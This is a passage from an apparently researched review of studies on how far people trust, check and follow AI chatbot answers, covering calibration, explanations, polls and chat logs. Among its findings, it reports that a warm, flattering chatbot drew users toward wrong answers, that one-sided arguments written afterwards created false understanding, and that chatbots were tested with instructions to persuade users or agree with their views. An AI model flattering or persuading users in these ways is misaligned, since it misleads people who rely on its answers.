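With the default wording, users did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached users.

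The evidence for a calibration gap is less uniform. The difference between the users' error and the model's was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o, whose confidence tended to be too low. The researchers also used harder questions than usual to get an even spread of model confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of these right, compared with 85% on a larger sample, so participants who expected 85% would look overconfident even if they had read every answer carefully. The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, though, or the gap for PaLM 2, which scored about the same on both sets.

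In a second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each answer, combining three levels of stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Users' confidence closely followed the stated certainty. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5). But discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra words didn't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

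Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the responses worded "not sure" at 65% confidence or below, "somewhat sure" above that and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. The matched rows in the table show the improvement. However, no participant used such a system, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's users had a calibration error of 0.203 and a discrimination of 0.649, which is a smaller improvement. A further experiment with 81 people and different prompts gave similar results.

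Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its argument. For one physics question, a short "not sure" version cast doubt on the correct answer, A, and gave D as the answer. Some of the drop in users' confidence may therefore have come from worse reasoning rather than more honest wording.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The wording didn't improve their accuracy because knowing that an answer is doubtful is little use without a better alternative.

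### Later models

All three models are now well out of date, but later studies have tested parts of the result on newer ones. Moore's preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and found that two had better-calibrated confidence than its human tester. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. On one narrow task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six leading models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

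Outsiders have to run such tests partly because developers now publish less. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that GPT-4's release reported how training on human feedback affects calibration, but later releases have not.

Newer work on users is somewhat more encouraging. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as clearly more accurate than hallucinated ones, so people have some ability to tell them apart. That ability presumably depends on how obvious the hallucinations are. The same study found that frequent refusals did not make a system's remaining answers seem more accurate, although a person who readily admits ignorance might seem more believable when they do answer.

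*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people were more accurate overall with medium-length answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit.

### Explanations for people who can't check

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

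False trust here means the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
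| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, both that increase and the 7-point improvement from two-sided explanations could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues fits the conclusion better than these figures do, because it found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

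In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not show how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of those accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged more accurately. People seem to have treated a feeling of understanding as evidence, although they may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

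### Warmth and the decision to check

A friendly tone doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

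When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. It could do this without significantly reducing accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so the warm chatbot could draw people from one wrong answer to another. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore increase agreement in general, not especially when the answer is wrong. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared two levels of warmth.

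Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so using the chatbot or not checking its answers may have influenced the ratings.

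People were more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no measurable difference.

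## What do people do when the AI's advice is wrong?

People mostly follow wrong AI advice, at least when they have asked for it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured this by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In both, wrong advice left people less accurate than no advice did, and access to AI made them more confident. But both experiments gave wrong answers far more often than a chatbot normally does, so they can't show on their own whether having chatbots makes people worse off.

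### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in all. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

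A chat assistant based on GPT-4o appeared beside each problem, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the problems right. Another 238 had the assistant, and they got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and people who happened to get wrong advice on more problems were not significantly less confident.

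Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stay in charge of the reasoning.

### What the 80% figure counts

The most quoted result is that people followed the AI's wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, introduces the study by saying that people "accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time". That percentage covers only problems on which participants opened the chat, and they opened it on only 52.8% of the problems where it would give wrong advice. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such problems (0.528 × 0.798).

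Even the 42% figure overstates how many errors the assistant caused. The assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got 54% of the problems wrong anyway. With a faulty assistant available, they got 68.5% wrong, or about 14 more errors per 100 problems. Most of the other 28 or so wrong answers they followed would probably have been errors without the assistant. Schemmer and colleagues' measures could separate these cases, but they require a first answer given before the advice is shown, which Shaw and Nave did not collect.

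For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much people thought. Someone who works out 10 cents, then opens the chat and reads "10 cents", has followed wrong advice without surrendering much. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73% of the cases where people opened the chat and the AI was wrong as surrender, but they observed only overreliance and inferred the lack of scrutiny.

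### Time pressure, payment and personal differences

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one problem each person solved without the assistant. It did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice once they had opened the chat (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a time limit). But rejecting wrong advice helped less under time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were more than twice as likely to give another wrong answer as the right one.

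In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. Among people who opened the chat, the share rejecting wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share following right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. Participants had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier.

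| Share of problems solved correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also helped people a great deal when they worked alone. Compared with working alone, using a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points in the unpaid group and 19 in the paid group. The difference between those drops could easily be chance, because each person attempted only one problem without the assistant. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. People who can solve more problems themselves have more correct answers to lose when the advice is bad.

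Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately. This matters because people get feedback much less often outside the laboratory. Someone who repeats a wrong date at dinner may never learn it was wrong, though an airline passenger who believes an invented rule about free flight changes will find out when the bill arrives.

Of the personal differences measured, trust in AI was most consistently linked to following wrong advice. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice after opening the chat, and the pattern was similar in the second. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience with the assistant may have affected the ratings. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed wrong advice less often in the first experiment but not in the second. People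 who enjoy thinking hard resisted wrong advice better in the pooled data, but this trait did not reliably predict in either of the first two experiments whether people who had opened the chat would follow wrong advice.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they can't answer a question. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants and used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about, since language models learn largely from text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

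Participants typed their own answers. The researchers counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as suspending judgement, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of asking a live AI model. The rate of suspended judgment was 36% without AI and 6% with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b (310 people) used recorded wrong answers. In that study, the rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

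The other three studies each had 812 to 853 participants and added payment for half of them. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Study 2 also asked how confident people were in each answer. Study 3 dropped that question because it may have encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule beside every film question so people would remember it. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in a search engine.

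| | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 2, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, although those with AI answered correctly about a third as often. Payment made little difference, as paid participants' confidence averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

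Unsolicited advice reduced suspension about as much as advice people had requested. The effect therefore doesn't depend on someone choosing to consult a chatbot, so it may also apply to people who only wanted a list of search results.

The fall in correct answers suggests that the AI not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also led some participants to give up answers that would have scored as right. But the marking accepted vague answers. "A car" counted as correct for a character's blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, and green, brown and blue all counted for the turtle. Someone working alone could score with "a car", while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" could not. Part of the fall may therefore come from specific wrong answers replacing vague guesses.

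### What payment changed

Paid participants lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one, so answering made money on average only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the figures in the table, those with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over six questions, while those without it lost 3 to 7 cents. Both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

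Payment made people more careful with the advice. In Study 2, paid participants asked for it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. In Study 4, participants couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but those who were paid still gave twice as many correct answers as those who weren't. The researchers did not record whether participants looked things up elsewhere, so some of this improvement may have come from using a search engine rather than thinking harder.

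Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to bring back "I don't know" when AI was available. They tested this with an interaction, the difference between two effects of payment:

interaction = (paid − unpaid, with AI) − (paid − unpaid, without AI)

They expected a clearly negative estimate, but the three estimates were −3.4, −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that AI and payment act largely independently.

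That conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. In Study 4, payment raised suspension from 1.2% to 7.1% with AI, almost a sixfold increase, and from 34.5% to 39.3% without it. In relative terms, payment had a much larger effect with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Either way, most of the gap between people with and without AI remained.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set themselves a lower threshold for answering when a fluent reply is available. Their confidence data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that people mistakenly believed the AI and their threshold may not have changed. If people believe the AI's answer is 75% likely to be right, it is sensible for them to give it, even under a rule that penalises mistakes.

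### Was it a mistake to believe the AI?

Whether it is reasonable to follow advice depends on the evidence a person has at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed the AI's advice instead of answering "I don't know" can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and most people's experience is that chatbots are usually right.

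They would also have been right about the leading chatbots on these questions. When the researchers put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, each answered five correctly according to the paper's marking list. Someone who copied either chatbot would have scored 83%, compared with about 28% for unpaid participants working alone.

Philosophers call the general form of this defence the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets it out as follows. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, then you will be right most often if you replace your own judgement with its answer. Mixing in your own opinion only lowers your accuracy. Take a question with two possible answers, an AI that is right 91% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree,

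P(AI right | they disagree) = (0.91 × 0.40) ÷ (0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.60) = 0.87

The person who sides with their own view in every disagreement will be wrong about seven times in eight.

Lange rejects complete deference to AI, partly because it lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert is reaching the limits of their knowledge. Users may also assume that an AI has considered whatever they know. Lange thinks people should defer to a proven system by default, except when the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably missed.

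The film questions arguably fall under the first exception, but a participant would have had to know that language models are weak on visual details that nobody writes down. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that a tool is a legitimate authority when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do, as they do with a calculator. This condition is hard to meet with chatbots. Step 3.5 Flash called the pet in one film a monkey, a falcon or a dove, while all three newer chatbots in the comparison correctly called it a cat.

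Deference to the AI is harder to defend as rational in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The assistant was wrong about half the time, while the paid participants could solve 64% of the problems alone, and they learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they opened the chat and got wrong advice, they still followed it 58% of the time. By then they had evidence of the assistant's repeated errors, but each person saw only about three faulty problems, which isn't much experience to learn from.

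### How reliable does the AI have to be?

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and their own figures can show when access to AI pays off. If the assistant is right on a share *r* of problems, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, then

accuracy with AI = *r* × 71.0% + (1 − *r*) × 31.5%

People working alone scored 45.8%, and the average score with an assistant equals this when the assistant is right about 36% of the time (*r* ≈ 0.36). An assistant that was right more often than that would therefore improve average scores on these problems. With an assistant that was wrong half the time, the average was about 51%.

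At 91% reliability, the formula implies that people would answer 67% of problems correctly. Out of 100 problems, they would miss about 26 that the assistant got right and about 6 that it got wrong. Unused good advice would cause more errors than bad advice, mainly because people left the chat closed on nearly half of the problems. This projection is rough because people would probably open a more reliable assistant more often.

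The average also gives every error the same weight. That is reasonable for puzzles about bats and balls, but the harm from following one wrong answer about a drug dose could outweigh the benefit of many right ones.

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. This is a sensible goal for designers but a very demanding test of users. Anyone who defers to a 91% reliable source will be misled by some of the other 9% of its answers unless they know which ones to reject.

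### Medical decisions

The track-record argument also depends on people getting the same reliability from a model that it shows in tests. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether they do, with 1,298 people in Britain. 404 Media reports that the researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do next.

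*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models, working alone, identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* notes that they did worse than the control group at identifying relevant conditions. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*.

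Overreliance can't explain most of this gap, because a participant who pasted in the whole scenario and copied the model's answer should have been right about 95% of the time. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three other problems. People often didn't know what information to give, and small differences in wording produced very different answers. The third problem, and the only one that is clearly a failure to judge advice, is that the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones and users struggled to tell them apart.

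Deferring more to the model would only partly solve the problem in real life, because a person with a headache doesn't have a doctor's written summary to paste in. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the difference between such prepared cases and what patients actually type the "preformulation gap". The track-record argument should therefore look at how ordinary people do with the model, and in this trial they did no better than people using a search engine or their own judgement.

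The three models are now old, and some newer evidence concerns errors by the AI itself. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how the test is set up. If the figures hold in ordinary use, following the advice more closely would be dangerous.

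### Political knowledge

Chatbots did better in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that researches AI risks. The researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters after the 2024 general election and estimate that 13% had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote, although only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks.

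The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 people on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. Some did their research with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine.

Researching a topic increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by about as much with chatbots as with search. The gap between belief in true and false statements widened by an estimated 0.26 more on researched topics than on the others. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, which rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots but not a modest one. By the usual standard, this doesn't establish equivalence, because the range is wider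 than the band Luettgau and colleagues had set in advance as negligible, though they treat the result as practically no difference. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

Another 1,711 people used GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, instructions to persuade them, or instructions to agree with their existing views. Telling the model to persuade or agree did not measurably change what people learned.

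The experiment measured the net result when chatbots make errors at their normal rate, which is closer to daily life than testing a chatbot built to fail. It didn't count how often the chatbots were wrong or how often people believed them when they were. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", but still advises people to check other sources. The study covered one country and short sessions with a handful of models, and its participants had been told to do research, which is not how most people come across a political claim.

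Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help and did about as well as people using Google on most measures.

Together, the medical and political studies suggest that the benefit of using a chatbot depends heavily on what people would otherwise do. Shaw and Nave compared a chatbot with no help, and a chatbot with ordinary accuracy would easily be better than that. Compared with a search engine, chatbots saved a little time on political questions and did not improve medical decisions. This comparison is also becoming harder to make, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer first.

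## How much does the public trust AI answers, and how often does it check them?

In surveys from the past two years, the share of people who say they trust AI answers ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds, mostly because pollsters surveyed different groups. People who already use AI for news or health advice are two to four times as likely to trust it as people who don't. There is much less evidence on how often people check the answers. Neither what people say they check in surveys nor what they type next in chat logs shows how many wrong answers they catch.

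### What people say they trust

The largest recent survey is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The 2026 edition draws on a YouGov survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries, according to PPC Land's *News sites are dying* (2026). The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is higher among people who use chatbots for news (44%) than among everyone else (17%).

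Health polls show a wider gap in trust between people who use AI for advice and people who don't. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 how much they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 69% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 18% of those who hadn't. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%.

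In two surveys, about half of the people who had seen AI summaries in search results said they trusted them at least somewhat. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 53% of Americans who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in the information. The Reuters Institute's 2025 report on generative AI and news found that 50% of people who saw AI answers in search trusted them. A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked people in 47 countries about AI systems in general, and 46% were willing to trust them.

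| Poll | Subject | All adults | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | News from chatbots | 20% | 44% | 17% |
| KFF | AI on physical health | about 33% | 69% | 18% |
| KFF | AI on mental health | about 23% | 62% | 16% |

(The KFF figures for all adults are calculated from the other two columns and the share of adults who had used AI for each purpose, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health.)

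### Why the figures differ

Non-users gave nearly the same answer in all three rows, although one survey covered news globally and the other covered health in the US. The overall figures differ partly because users trust health answers more than news answers, and partly because more people use chatbots for health. About 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey had used a chatbot for news in the past week. If 29% had, and trust among users and non-users stayed the same, the overall figure would be 25% instead of 20%.

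The choice of words matters at least as much. Pew's 53% includes everyone who had "some" trust in AI summaries, and only 6% trusted them a lot. From the same answers, a journalist could accurately write either "half of Americans trust AI summaries" or "hardly any Americans trust AI summaries a lot". The same is true of usefulness, since one in five found the summaries extremely or very useful and another 52% found them somewhat useful.

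Pollsters also ask about different kinds of trust. In a CNN poll from June 2026, described in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' interests. That question is about the developers' motives, and someone who thinks an AI company would sell their data can still believe its chatbot's answers to simple questions.

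Some survey samples are unlike the population. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from the marketing agency Clear Spark Digital carried by National Law Review, reports that only 17.4% of AI users always verify the information they get. Hardly any other surveys have asked this so directly, but just 2.4% of the agency's 2,127 respondents had never used an AI tool to find information. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, about half never used chatbots and three in ten said they did not read AI search summaries. The agency's respondents were evidently much keener on AI than Americans in general, so the 17.4% may not apply to anyone else.

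Even with a perfect sample, the gap in trust between users and non-users would be hard to interpret. Trust may lead people to try a chatbot, good experiences may build trust, and people who notice a chatbot make a serious mistake may stop using it. The Reuters Institute leans towards the first explanation. In countries where people trust chatbots more for news, they also use them more, and the link is much stronger than for social media, where people often come across news without looking for it. That explanation is plausible, but a single survey can't separate it from the other two.

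Among chatbot users, 44% trust chatbot news, while 37% of all people trust news. This difference doesn't show that chatbot users prefer the chatbot, because people who use chatbots for news are unusually keen on news. The most intensive news consumers are more than twice as likely to use chatbots for news as people who get news once a day (18% and 7%), and they may well trust ordinary news more than average too.

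### Using answers without trusting them

Many Americans use AI, but more are pessimistic than optimistic about its effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily and six in ten read AI search summaries. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one, and about two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30, who are especially heavy users of AI, were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

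People can be pessimistic about AI's effect on society and still trust a chatbot to give the right opening hours for the post office, so this is less contradictory than it looks. Roughly three in ten people said chatbots helped them stay informed, compared with 5% who said chatbots hurt their ability to do so.

Many people use AI for things they don't trust it to do. If 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust that news, then 56% use it without saying they trust it. In KFF's March poll, about three in ten people who had used AI for physical health advice had little or no trust in it on health. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of those who uploaded it said they were worried about its privacy.

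Some 65% of AI health users said a major reason for using it was wanting quick or immediate information, while only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. About one in five said they could not afford to see a provider, and among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. These people may have judged quite accurately that the chatbot was worse than a doctor but better than nothing. This fits Lee and See's account of automation, in which workload and lack of time affect reliance separately from trust. Reliance therefore might not fall much if stated trust falls, at least among people who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

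### How many people click through

A figure from the Digital News Report has caused some confusion in the press. The summary of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports in one sentence that 44% of active users trust news from AI and that only 4% regularly go on to the original sources. A reader would naturally take both percentages as shares of users and conclude that 96% of people who get news from chatbots hardly ever open a source.

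The 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news at all. The Reuters Institute's chapter says so, and one of the report's co-authors, Amy Ross Arguedas, repeats it in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026). In the 27 countries where the survey asked about clicking, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of people always or often clicked through to the original source. So the share among users is

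4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%

Both inputs are rounded, so the true share of chatbot news users who say they always or often click through could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%, roughly ten times the misread figure.

The same mistake affects comparisons with other platforms. Across all respondents, 19% often click through from search engines and 17% from social media, but far more people use those platforms than chatbots for news. So the gap between 19% for search engines and 4% for chatbots is weak evidence of how careful chatbot users are.

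The share of chatbot news users who often click through probably varies widely between countries. In South Korea, 14% of respondents use chatbots for news and 8% often click through, which implies that more than half of users do so. In Britain the figures are 4% and 1%, or about a quarter of users. With roughly 2,000 respondents per country, though, the British estimate is based on only about 80 users, and rounding alone would allow anything from 11% to 43%.

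ABC News's round-up of the June polls twice reports a figure for all adults as if it were for AI users only. It says 42% of chatbot users use them to search for information, but Gottfried and colleagues report about four in ten of all adults. Only half of adults use chatbots, so the share among users must be about 85%. ABC News also says that 56% of people who use AI for health at least monthly are confident they can tell true answers from false ones. KFF (2026), which surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026, gives 56% for all adults and 69% for monthly users.

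### What a click tells us

Clicking is an imperfect measure of checking, because chatbot users who click through most often do so for more detail (51%). They were less likely to give this reason than people clicking from search (59%) or social media (60%), and more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. This suggests that chatbot users who click are somewhat more sceptical than other clickers, though it doesn't show that they found anything wrong.

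All of these figures are also self-reported, and Ross Arguedas points out that people may not remember what they did, or may report what they think sounds good. Checking sources sounds respectable, so the figures probably overstate how often people do it. People look less diligent in their behaviour on search pages. According to The Star's *People are already skipping search links in favour of AI summaries* (2025), Pew found in 2025 that most users ignored the links below an AI summary. Some of them will have wanted only a quick fact they half remembered, and had no need to go further.

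A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in places with low press freedom or low trust in news, such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary. Errors in the chatbot's assessments would affect how these users judge the other news they read.

For health, the closest available measure of checking is whether people later saw a professional. KFF's March poll found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. These figures could overstate checking, because people who see a doctor may not mention the chatbot, or understate it, because people can check in other ways, such as reading the dose on a packet. More than half of those who used AI for physical health had used it to help decide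 whether to seek care (16% of all adults, out of the 29% who used it for physical health). If someone stays at home because a chatbot wrongly told them to, they miss care they need, and no doctor gets a chance to spot the mistake.

In a later poll, KFF asked people how often they check health information, but only if they get it from social media. Of these, 36% follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, 35% consult another online source and 21% check a health agency's website. KFF suggests that few social media and AI users validate what they read, perhaps because they are confident they can tell true from false. The figures may be a reasonable hint about AI users, but social media posts come from strangers with visible names and motives, which gives readers different reasons for doubt.

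### What users write back

Chat logs avoid the problem of self-report. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 conversations, counting an assistant's answer and the user's next message as one exchange. About two thirds of the exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. The rest came from WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent.

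A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups. Checking means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" Challenging means disputing the answer or offering a correction. Accepting means carrying on without visible doubt, whether or not the user agrees. The fourth group contains messages that did not respond to a checkable claim or were too ambiguous to classify. Excluding the fourth group left 368,644 exchanges, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

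This is more doubt than the polls might suggest, but it is unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for writing (5.2%). A likely reason is that users notice a bad answer at once when a program won't run, but can easily miss a wrong date in an essay if it looks plausible.

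Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, because users questioned answers throughout some conversations and not at all in others. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that checking depended mostly on the person.

The answers often sounded as though they had sources. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% used phrases that invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out link. Answers with such phrases were barely more likely than others to include a link (a correlation of 0.03).

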